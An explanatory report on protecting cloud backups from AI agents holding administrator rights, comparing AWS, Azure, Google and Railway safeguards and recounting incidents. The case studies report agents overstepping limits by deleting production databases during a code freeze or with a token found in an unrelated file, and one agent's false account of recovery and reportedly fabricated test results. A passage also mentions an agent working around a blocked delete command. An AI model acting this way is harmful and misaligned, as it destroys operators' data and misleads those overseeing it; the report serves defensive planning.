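Closing an AWS account also destroys its backups, but more slowly. AWS deletes a closed account's contents after 90 days, including backup vaults under a compliance lock. A logically air-gapped vault doesn't extend this limit, although an approval team can grant access for a restore until the period ends. Google Cloud customers can block a project's deletion by placing a lien on it, but certain project owners can remove the lien and then delete the project. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* therefore recommends requiring several people to approve the removal.

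The agent may also stop new backups without touching the old ones. On an immutable Azure vault, an administrator can still stop protecting a database as long as the existing copies are kept until they expire. According to Microsoft, the administrator can also change the backup schedule. Suppose the shop keeps each nightly copy for 30 days and an agent stops the backup job on 1 June. By 20 June the newest copy is almost three weeks old, and by early July every copy has expired, even though the lock has worked as designed. Multi-user authorization can cover both changes, but the operator can choose to exclude them.

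On AWS, mismatched settings can have the same effect. A backup job fails if it specifies a retention period outside the locked vault's limits. An agent could cause this by accident while cleaning up the backup plan, and the operator might not find out until they try to restore.

A lock also does not check whether the data was already damaged when the backup ran, so the vault preserves gradual damage, such as a month of missing orders.

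Some changes block a restore or disclose data without deleting anything. AWS notes that someone can disable the machine image behind a virtual server's backup, which prevents a restore until the image is enabled again. Vault Lock also doesn't stop a user with the right permission from sharing certain disk snapshots with other accounts, which may leak the customer data in them.

The table compares how the mechanisms protect backups from an agent with administrator rights in the production account. When a service stores data in its own account, the second column shows where the customer manages the backup.

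| Mechanism | In the production account? | Can its administrator remove the protection? | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion protection | Yes | Yes, at once | Doesn't cover commands inside the database |
| RDS automated backups and manual snapshots | Yes | Yes, by deleting them | One identity can delete database and copies |
| Azure soft delete | Usually | Often not the feature itself, but can shorten the period unless it is always-on | The deletion becomes final if nobody notices |
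| S3 Object Lock or AWS Vault Lock, governance mode | Either | Yes, with the right permission | The administrator's override |
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | Either | No | Account closure; key deletion; corrupted data |
| AWS Vault Lock, compliance mode | Either | Only during the grace period | Account closure; key deletion; a stopped backup plan |
| AWS logically air-gapped vault | Either; AWS holds the data | No | Account closure; a customer's own key; a stopped backup plan |
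| Azure immutable vault, enabled only | Either | Yes | The administrator can disable immutability |
| Azure immutable vault, locked | Either | No | A stopped backup plan; corrupted data |
| Azure multi-user authorization | The guard can be in another tenant | Not without permission on the guard | One person or agent may hold both roles |
| Google Cloud backup vault | Either; Google holds the data | Not for existing backups during enforced retention | Project deletion; a short minimum period |
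| Snowflake write-once backup | Inside the same platform | No, according to Snowflake | Data not yet backed up; corrupted data |

### Official guidance

Government advice on backups mostly concerns ransomware, which raises a similar problem because the intruder often has an administrator's credentials. The first of the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* is that backups should withstand destructive actions. A service can achieve this by refusing deletion requests, delaying them, or accepting them only through a separate channel. Under the other principles, the service should prevent an attacker from locking the customer out of every backup, keep older versions available in case newer ones are corrupt, manage keys robustly, and raise an alert when someone makes a significant change.

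A compliance lock meets only part of the first of these principles. AWS's approval team addresses lockout, and long retention addresses corruption. The principle about alerts matters most when someone has quietly stopped a backup plan, because a lock doesn't help in that case. An alert would be much less useful if it went only to a mailbox or dashboard the agent controls.

The *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, recommends keeping offline, encrypted backups and regularly testing that they are available and intact. No command the agent sends can reach an offline copy. The guide also suggests using more than one cloud provider, in case an attack affects all of a customer's accounts with the same vendor. It advises caution with immutable storage, which may conflict with some regulations and can be expensive if misconfigured.

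Guidance written for agents focuses more on what happens before an action. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in assessing risk, and recommends human approval before irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data. An operator's backups therefore affect which actions need approval. Deleting a table is reversible if a tested, independent backup exists, but may not be if the only copy is a snapshot the agent can also delete.

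### The cost of a lock that nobody can lift

A strict lock makes some mistakes permanent. AWS warns that if a backup in a locked vault has its retention set to "Always", the customer can never delete it and keeps paying for it. On S3, any user with permission to set retention can also extend it, and in compliance mode nobody can shorten it afterwards. An agent with that permission could therefore run up storage charges that no backup or rollback would reverse.

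For illustration, suppose one of the shop's backups costs $10 a month to store.

- Kept for 30 days: about $10.
- Kept for 100 years, roughly the longest period that AWS Vault Lock accepts as a setting: 10 × 12 × 100 = $12,000.
- Seven nightly backups with the same mistake: 7 × 12,000 = $84,000.

The shop could avoid paying by closing the account, but this would also destroy everything else in it. A maximum retention period is therefore worth setting along with a minimum, because AWS Backup then rejects new backups with longer retention periods. AWS also suggests testing retention settings in S3's governance mode before using compliance mode. In its documentation for Azure in China, Microsoft describes a cheaper compromise, in which the vault keeps backups for, say, 180 days but makes them immutable only for the first 30. This lets the operator save money by deleting older copies, but the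 agent can delete them too.

Locks may also conflict with duties to erase data. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right, in some circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data. If a customer of the shop makes such a request, the operator can delete the live record at once but can't remove it from a locked backup. The UK's data protection regulator accepts that erased data may remain in backups for a limited time if the organisation doesn't use it for anything else. A 30-day lock fits that condition much better than a ten-year one. The operator also needs a record of past erasure requests that survives the incident, because restoring an old backup also restores the erased data.

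Some organisations encrypt each customer's data with a separate key, so that they can erase one customer's data by destroying that key. This makes erasure possible even when the backup is locked against deletion. However, an agent that can destroy one customer's key may be able to destroy them all, which would leave the shop with an immutable backup that nobody can read.

### What documentation cannot show

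Provider documentation is the best evidence of what a provider promises its service will do. It is much weaker evidence of how many customers use the protections, and most of the strict ones are optional. An RDS database created outside the console may not have deletion protection, AWS vaults have no lock unless someone adds one or chooses the air-gapped type, and Azure's immutability is reversible until someone takes a further step. Default settings also vary by region and date. According to Microsoft's instructions from December 2025, users in most regions could still disable soft delete for one type of vault from the web portal.

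AWS reports a vault as locked even during the grace period, when an administrator can still remove the lock. An operator therefore has to check the date when the lock becomes permanent, and should also try to delete an expendable backup using the agent's identity.

A promise that a backup will exist also doesn't guarantee that it will restore. Copies to a logically air-gapped vault often fail because the customer hasn't granted enough permission on its encryption keys, which AWS lists among the most common customer errors. Copies can also fail if an automatic security tool revokes the temporary sharing they require. Restoring a virtual server can fail if the account accepts machine images only from approved sources and the backup service isn't one of them.

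AWS notes that its services make backups independently, so copies of different services may come from slightly different moments and be inconsistent even when every restore succeeds. If the shop restores its orders from 02:00 and its payment records from 02:20, some payments will have no matching order. AWS recommends aligning the backup schedules, testing restores regularly and checking consistency across services, because a successful restore shows only that the backup was readable.

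## Losses caused by people, intruders and providers

Companies were losing production data through administrators' accounts long before they gave AI agents the same access. Some have described their losses in detail, and their reports are better evidence of which copies survive and how long a restore takes than documentation is. However, each report covers a single incident and usually comes from a company with a reputation to protect.

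### An intruder in the control panel

Code Spaces, a company that hosted customers' source code on AWS, closed in June 2014 after an intruder deleted most of its data and backups. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the company's notice to its customers.

The 12-hour incident began with a flood of traffic against the company's servers, a kind of attack its staff were used to handling. They then found messages in their AWS control panel demanding a large fee to stop the flood. The staff concluded that nobody had broken into the servers themselves, because the intruder had no keys to them. They changed the panel's passwords, but the intruder had already created several spare logins and used them to start deleting things. By the time the staff regained control, the intruder had deleted every disk snapshot, S3 bucket and machine image, along with some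 of the disks and servers.

The intruder did all this through the control plane, without logging in to a server or a database. Code Spaces also listed "offsite backups" among its losses, without explaining where they were. The intruder presumably reached them through the control plane too.

Customers could still export all the live repositories kept in Git, a system that records the history of source code, but every backup of them was gone. The company closed because it couldn't afford the recovery and the refunds it expected to owe. It wrote the notice during the crisis and didn't explain how the intruder got in, so the case is better evidence of what an intruder could destroy through the panel than of how to keep one out.

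### A delete command on the wrong server

GitLab, a service for storing and discussing code, lost about six hours of data on 31 January 2017 because of an engineer's mistake. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) traces the loss to a spike in load that stopped the replica from keeping up with the main database. Part of the load came from a background job deleting a GitLab employee's account because a troll had reported the employee for abuse.

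To rebuild the replica, the engineers had to empty its data directory and copy everything across again. The copying tool waited without printing anything useful, and one engineer suspected that leftover files were the cause. At about 23:30 UTC, he went to delete the directory again but ran the command on the main server. He stopped it after a second or two. Only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained, according to GitLab's first incident report (2017).

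The company had several kinds of copy, and most of them were no help.

| Copy | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Replica | They had already emptied it in order to rebuild it |
| Daily export of the database to S3 | The storage container was empty |
| Daily disk snapshots on Azure | Nobody had enabled them for the database servers |
| Automatic snapshot for the test environment | Intact, but almost a day old |
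| Manual snapshot for the test environment | Intact and about six hours old |

The exports had been failing because the export program was for PostgreSQL 9.2 and the database ran version 9.6. The job ran on a server without a database, so GitLab's software couldn't detect the right version and chose the older one. Each failure triggered an e-mail, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked the required authentication. Nobody was responsible for testing restores, so the company didn't discover the problem until it needed a backup.

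The engineers restored the manual snapshot, which one of them had taken at 17:20 only because he wanted fresh data for a load test.

- Lost work with the manual snapshot: 23:30 − 17:20 = 6 hours 10 minutes.
- Lost work with the automatic one, which GitLab took at 01:00: 23:30 − 01:00 = 22 hours 30 minutes.

GitLab estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately. Copying the data back from the test environment's cheap, slow disks took around 18 hours. The test copy also lacked customers' webhooks (settings that send automatic messages to other services), so engineers had to recover them from the original snapshot.

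GitLab decided to put more effort into recovery than into blocking dangerous commands. It argued that a safer delete command would protect against that one mistake but not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. It began taking snapshots every hour and planned automated restore tests with a named owner. But when it published the post-mortem, its newest export was three days old, because it made exports from a replica and was still rebuilding its replicas.

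### A deletion by the provider

In 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost one of its private clouds (groups of servers reserved for one customer) because of a mistake its provider, Google Cloud, had made a year earlier. Google staff had left one field blank when they set up the private cloud with an internal tool in early 2023, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). The system filled in a fixed term of one year and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google did not warn UniSuper because it sent notifications only for deletions that a customer had requested.

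In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said it had duplicated its systems in two geographic areas, but the deletion had removed both copies. It said backups with another provider had limited the data loss. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) concluded that without this outside backup the fund would have lost everything it kept with Google.

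Google's account of 24 May contradicts that conclusion. The fund's backups in Google Cloud Storage in the same region survived, and Google said that they and third-party backup software were instrumental in the recovery. The deletion did not affect the fund's other private clouds or its Google account. UniSuper has since added a note to its statement referring readers to Google's clarification.

The two accounts are compatible on backups, because UniSuper could have used copies from both providers. Neither company has said how much data came from each, so it is unclear whether either set would have been enough by itself. The accounts are harder to reconcile on location. Google describes a private cloud spread across two zones, which are separate sites within one region. The joint statement uses the word "geographies", which may have been a loose term for these zones.

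The case therefore supports keeping backups outside the resource they copy, but it is weak evidence that they must be with another provider. Still, UniSuper couldn't have known that a provider's mistake would affect only one private cloud. A provider can also cut off a customer without deleting anything. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked the hosting company Railway's account and took its infrastructure offline, as The Pragmatic Engineer notes in a later introduction to the same article. Backups in a blocked account may be intact, but the customer can't restore them until the provider lifts the block.

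UniSuper's recovery was slow even though it had surviving backups. Capital Brief dates the outage from 3 May, while The Pragmatic Engineer gives 29 April. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) reported that the fund planned to show members their balances as of 29 April when services began to return on 9 May, which may explain the earlier date. Services were fully back by 15 May, according to IT Brew (2024), so the outage lasted either 12 or 16 days. The teams had to rebuild network settings, security settings and applications as well as restore the data. An operator who tests only whether the data loads will underestimate how long recovery takes.

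### Encryption with a key the victim doesn't have

Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes two victims of a ransomware campaign against S3 customers. The attacker, which Halcyon calls Codefinger, made files unreadable without first deleting them. Halcyon sells protection against ransomware.

The attacker had a leaked or stolen AWS access key that could read and write the victim's files. S3 let customers encrypt files with their own key, a feature called SSE-C, and the attacker used it to encrypt the victim's files with a key that only the attacker had. S3 discards such a key after using it, and the code it logs isn't enough to reconstruct the key. The attacker then set the files to be deleted within seven days and left a ransom note.

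AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* describes how attackers overwrote files with newly encrypted copies. AWS's automatic defences stopped a high percentage of attempts, but the company couldn't reliably distinguish the rest from legitimate use because the credentials were valid.

Halcyon wrote that victims had no known way to recover the data without paying, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) adds that victims could restore their files if they had turned on versioning. S3 then keeps the earlier copies, which are safe unless the stolen credentials allow the attacker to delete them. AWS also recommends copying critical data to another bucket, perhaps in another account.

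The encryption step needed permission to read and write files, but not to delete them. Removing only an agent's delete rights would therefore not have protected the data from this kind of loss.

AWS has since closed this route for many customers. *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026) announced that S3 would disable SSE-C for all new storage buckets, and for existing ones in accounts that had no files encrypted this way. Accounts that already used the feature keep their existing settings. Customers who need it elsewhere must turn it on with a separate command, according to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*. The change stops an intruder who can only read and write files, but not an agent or intruder with full administrative rights, who can turn the feature back on.

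### How often ransomware attackers reach the backups

Ransomware attackers have a reason to look for backups, since a victim who can restore the data is under less pressure to pay. In early 2024, the security company Sophos commissioned the research agency Vanson Bourne to survey 2,974 IT and cybersecurity professionals at organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. Adam's *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* reports that 94% said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and that 57% of those attempts succeeded. Attackers therefore compromised the backups of about 54% of all victims (0.94 × 0.57). The success rate varied by sector, from 30% in IT, technology and telecoms to 79% in energy and utilities.

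Veeam, which sells backup software, found a similar rate of attempts. It surveyed 1,300 organisations, 900 of which had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year (Veeam, 2025). Attackers targeted the backup storage in 89% of attacks, and in those cases they modified or deleted about a third of it (Computer Weekly, 2025). Sophos counted successful attempts to compromise backups, whereas Veeam measured how much of the storage attackers changed or deleted, so Veeam's lower figure probably doesn't mean that backups had become safer.

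In the Sophos survey, 67% of organisations with compromised backups paid the ransom, compared with 36% of the others. Only 26% had fully recovered within a week, compared with 46% of the others. Adam points out that poorly protected backups may reflect generally weak defences, so the loss of the backups may not explain the whole difference.

More recent surveys by both companies focus on recovery. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) draws on Vanson Bourne's survey of 2,158 victims between January and March 2026. Of those whose data was encrypted, 66% used backups to recover it and 48% paid the ransom, with some doing both. Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) found that 90% of the more than 900 security leaders surveyed were confident of recovering from an incident within their target time, but only 28% of ransomware victims said they had fully recovered their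 data.

One survey is more relevant to agents with administrative rights. The research firm Omdia asked 700 managers at companies with 1,000 to 9,999 employees about backups that even a privileged administrator can't change or delete. Only 16% had them, according to Compare the Cloud's *93% of IT Leaders Say Immutable Backups Are Critical for Ransomware*. Object First, which paid for the survey, sells backup storage and, like Sophos and Veeam, benefits if customers worry about their backups. All of these figures are self-reported.

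### Which lessons apply to agents

Shared authority is also a danger with agents, since an agent with Code Spaces' panel login could have deleted the same snapshots. An operator trying to stop an agent could also fail as the company did when it tried to shut out the intruder. The operator has to revoke every identity the agent can use, including any credentials it has created, since revoking one may leave the others working.

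Untested restores are just as dangerous when agents run the systems as when engineers do. GitLab's exports would have been missing no matter who deleted the database. The risk may grow if agents make more changes than engineers did, because a company will probably need its backups more often.

The survey figures describe attackers who target backups, so they don't apply to an agent's accidents. GitLab's accident is a closer comparison. The engineer sent a valid command to the wrong one of two similar servers, and the snapshots survived because his task didn't involve them. The ransomware figures are more relevant to an agent under an attacker's control, although they describe intrusions into whole organisations rather than into a single agent's account.

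Agents may also differ from people in how quickly they destroy data. The difference matters most when each copy needs its own command. A person deleting copies by hand might notice the mistake after the first one, while an agent running a script could delete them all before anyone looks. When a single command is enough, a person can destroy data quickly too, as GitLab's engineer did. Codefinger's victims had up to seven days before the files were due for deletion, and an operator can't expect as much time with an agent that deletes one copy after another.

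## Reported cases in which an agent destroyed data

Since July 2025, several operators have published accounts of agents wiping a production database or taking down a running service. Four well-known cases include enough detail to establish, at least roughly, what rights the agent held, what it destroyed, where the backups were, how the data was restored and how long that took. Most of the detail comes from the operators who gave the agents access and the companies whose platforms those operators used, and both had reasons to present events favourably to themselves.

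### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit hosts software and provides an agent that writes code. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, had been building an app with the agent for nine days when it deleted his production database. Replit hosted both the app and the database, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

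Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the production system. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent ran commands against production anyway. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still write to the database. By SaaStr's count, the deleted database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Both statements were wrong. Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked in a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY (2025). The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback restores. Lemkin's posts about the deletion and the recovery have the same date, so he probably had the data back within about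 a day, although neither post gives exact times.

SaaStr wrote that the agent had "lied". Whether or not it did, its output after the deletion was an unreliable account of what had happened. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says that the agent also reportedly produced fabricated test results and fake data. In one message the agent claimed to have destroyed months of work, though Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. A language model can give a confident answer about backups without having looked for any. An operator should therefore check the platform's own recovery tools before giving up or making changes that might overwrite a recoverable copy.

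The copy that saved Lemkin's data was on the same platform as the original, so the case supports keeping a backup in the same account for accidents. It is weak evidence about agents that try to destroy the rollback history, because nothing apart from this agent's own claim suggests that it did so. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had started to separate development databases from production ones automatically. That separation should prevent a repeat as long as the agent has no other credentials for production.

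### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses internally. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let it make changes to a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The Financial Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* (2026) adds that, according to these sources, the company's AI tools had the same permissions as its human staff, and nobody had approved the tools' changes, although a person's work would normally need approval.

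Amazon disputes much of this. In a published statement, it attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual command. It says the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Financial Times had reported at least two outages involving AI tools, but Amazon says the claim that a second one affected AWS is entirely false.

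Amazon's account of a misconfigured role, meaning one that allows more than someone intended, agrees with the unnamed sources' description of an agent with too much access. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment, but its statement doesn't address whether a person would have chosen to. It also gives no alternative to the 13-hour figure. A spokesperson told TechRadar that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, so presumably someone approved this one or changed the setting.

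Neither side mentions lost data or a restored backup, and Amazon hasn't explained how its engineers restored the service. The case is therefore evidence about access and downtime more than about backups. Even when all the data is safe, rebuilding the systems around it can take days, as it did for UniSuper. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

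Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering and machine learning courses. His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how a mistake about one file led an agent to delete his whole course platform.

Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources from written descriptions. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed there. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a second website to the same AWS setup. The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate, but he combined the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

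Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the setup as empty and began to create everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. While the agent did this, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the record of the duplicates with that of the production system. It then proposed running `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the clean-up. Grigorev, who hadn't noticed the swap, let it go ahead.

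The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev says in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had explicitly told the agent not to touch production. He had also been running it in a mode that skips permission prompts. By then neither the agent nor Grigorev was checking which resources the state file listed.

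Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because Amazon RDS made a snapshot every night at 2 a.m. The event log showed the latest snapshot, but the snapshot itself was gone. Grigorev told Rootly that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups. RDS can keep automated backups on request, but AWS support found that this command had requested the deletion of everything.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and confirmed that AWS still had a snapshot he couldn't see. Following a call and an internal escalation, AWS restored the snapshot to his account about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows when the platform came back online.

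The nightly snapshot was about 21 hours old when the agent deleted the database at around 11 p.m. If AWS restored only that snapshot, any homework submitted during those 21 hours would be missing. Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything, but he doesn't say whether any homework was submitted in that time or, if so, how AWS recovered it.

He now exports the database every night to S3 as files that Terraform doesn't manage. He also has an automatic restore test, which GitLab lacked in 2017. About an hour after the nightly backup, a script creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that the data is readable. The script then stops the new database but keeps it until the next night, so a recent copy is always ready to start.

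These measures would probably save the data if someone ran `terraform destroy` again. They offer less protection against an agent that does more than run that command, because Grigorev kept everything in one AWS account, and an administrator can get around the deletion protection and file versioning he turned on. He told Rootly that separate accounts would be right for a larger team but too much overhead for one person. Instead, he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

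Grigorev also doubts that blocking particular commands would work. He recalls a post about an agent that wrote a small program to delete files after a filter blocked the usual delete command. The story is second-hand, but it resembles the shell workaround that Li and colleagues observed.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described how the company lost its production database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on Railway, a hosting company.

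The agent deleted the database on 24 April 2026, though some retellings give the wrong date. Tom's Hardware (2026) shows Crane's post as published on 25 April, and Crane writes in it that the deletion happened the previous afternoon, a Friday. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date 27 April. Its AI-generated summary also puts the outage at 30 hours, apparently because Crane had been waiting more than 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data.

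By Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it found credentials that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk on which Railway stores a service's data. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to send a single delete request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send the platform commands. Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

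The volume held the production database. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is plausible, but the model wrote it after the deletion, so it may not reflect what led to the command. The deletion request is better evidence, and Railway published the same request in its own account.

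Crane's recent backups seemed to have disappeared along with the database. He found a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concluded that Railway stored the backups in the same place as the volume. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers could schedule these backups daily, weekly or monthly, and the platform kept them for 6, 27 or 89 days respectively. More frequent backups wouldn't have helped Crane if one request deleted every copy.

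The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. Restoring it got his customers working again, but without any bookings or new accounts from those three months. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from calendars, e-mail confirmations and the records of Stripe, a payment processor. Stripe was also still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database, a mismatch he expected to take weeks to sort out.

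#### Railway's recovery

Railway then recovered the data. The recovery took at most about three days, since Crane announced it in a message dated 27 April (reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer got all its data back.

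Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of customers' data in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, even if customers haven't set up backups themselves. He writes that the agent's request made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services. In Crane's account, the request destroyed them. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used. If it was a disaster backup, Railway recovered the data from a copy the agent couldn't reach. If it was one of the customer's own backups, the agent had only removed Crane's access to it.

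Earlier that month, on 13 April, a request through the same API had deleted another Railway customer's database volume. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the company's 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. The documentation said the same, but this is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway keeps off-site copies for everyone. Perhaps the copies didn't cover that volume, or perhaps support staff didn't normally use them for customers' mistakes, but in either case a customer could not have relied on them.

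#### The change to the API

Before the incident, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, but no time to undo one made through the API, which agents often use. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

With this 48-hour delay, Crane could have undone the Friday deletion himself until Sunday afternoon. He noticed the loss quickly, so he would have had plenty of time. A company that closed for the weekend and found the database missing on Monday evening would have been too late.

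Customers also have to be able to recover their data during the delay. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a customer who accidentally deleted a development volume in July 2026 and tried to recover it during the delay. The customer reattached the volume and saw the status "Ready", but couldn't browse the files because Railway still had the volume scheduled for deletion. The failure did little harm because the data was only for development, but it would have been more serious for Crane's customers.

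Abdelwahab recommends several other protections, but not all of them would have stopped this request. Railway lets users review a batch of changes before they take effect, but the agent bypassed that review by calling the API directly. A feature called Guardrails lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members, but when Abdelwahab wrote, it covered only two network settings, not deletion. He also recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which uses short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools. This helps unless a stronger token is still on the disk, where an agent with a shell can find it and use it to call the API, as Crane's did.

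### Who was at fault for the PocketOS deletion

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He had paid for the most capable model on offer, written safety rules into the project's settings and trusted Cursor's advertised protection against destructive commands. He also listed earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files and shut down running programs after its user told it not to run anything. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent. Crane concluded that instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard, and that the platform has to enforce the limits.

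Many readers blamed Crane. In *Bad Vibes*, José Goudet Alvim (2026) wrote that Crane should be ashamed of shifting responsibility for his own decisions onto a program, and that an agent cannot confess any more than a calculator can. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, criticised him for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it and for not knowing where his backups were. Several said that any business with paying customers should have kept a backup with another provider.

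Other commenters on the forum partly blamed Railway. They argued that a hosting company should clearly warn customers what a token can do. They also said that a platform should make deletions reversible for a few hours or days, because people delete things by mistake too. One pointed out that a human could easily have deleted the wrong volume if staging and production shared it.

Railway accepted some responsibility. Crane had written that every Railway token has full authority, but Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit one to a single workspace, project or environment. He conceded that the token creation process didn't make this option obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the job required. His reply only partly answers Crane's complaint, because the narrower tokens he describes limit where their holder can act, and only the separate system for third-party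 apps is described as offering finer permissions. A token for managing production domains might therefore still have been able to delete the production database.

Crane also wanted the API to require a confirmation that an agent couldn't supply, such as approval by text message or e-mail. Several commenters objected that programs need to delete things without a person present, and that an agent would answer "yes" to an ordinary prompt. One had built a compromise in which the first request only returns a list of what would be deleted and a code that authorises that specific deletion. A second request with the code carries it out. If Railway had used such a system, the list might have shown the agent that the volume belonged to production. But an agent that ignored the list could still have sent the second request, so delayed deletion is more dependable.

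When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

Most of this argument is about who should have prevented the deletion, but Crane and his critics agree that real backups belong in a different blast radius. Crane couldn't have changed how Railway's API worked, but he could have sent a nightly copy to another provider under a login the agent couldn't find. That would have reduced Friday afternoon's loss from three months of bookings to a day at most, however badly the agent, Cursor and Railway performed.

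Grigorev, by contrast, said that Claude was not to blame in his case, since he had seen the command and let it run. Amazon likewise blamed whoever set up the role. The three operators disagree about who was responsible, but all of them changed, or asked others to change, what an agent can access.

### The four cases compared

| Case | The agent's rights | What it destroyed | Where the backups were | What brought it back | Time |
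|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Could write to the production database | About 2,400 records | On the same platform | Replit's rollback | Probably about a day |
| Amazon's Kiro | Reportedly the same as its engineers' | An environment behind one AWS service in one region | Not disclosed; no report of lost data | Not disclosed | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |
| DataTalks.Club | Could delete the whole production setup, with no permission prompts | Database, automatic snapshots, servers and network | In the same account | A snapshot that only AWS could see | About 24 hours |
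| PocketOS | A token for the whole Railway account | Production volume and access to its recent backups | With the volume, by Crane's account; one usable copy was three months old | A copy held by Railway, which hasn't said which one | Up to three days |

In all three cases with lost data, the operator eventually got it back. Grigorev's data came from a copy that he hadn't known about and couldn't restore himself, and Crane's may have too. Such a copy can count as independent of the agent, but the provider decides whether to look for it, how long to keep it and how quickly to return it. The copy can also become unavailable for unrelated reasons, as Railway's customers found when Google Cloud blocked the company's account about a month after the PocketOS recovery.

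These rescues were also slow. Grigorev's recovery took 24 hours, and Crane may have waited more than two days. Either delay would have been too long for an online shop that had promised to be back within four hours. An independent backup under the shop's control might be a day old, but the shop could start restoring it immediately.

The four cases are a selected sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often data survives. Operators who quickly restore a backup have little reason to write about it, and those who lose everything may prefer to keep quiet, especially if customers might sue. The cases that become public tend to involve a well-known person, a large company, a dispute with a provider or an agent that produced a quotable apology.

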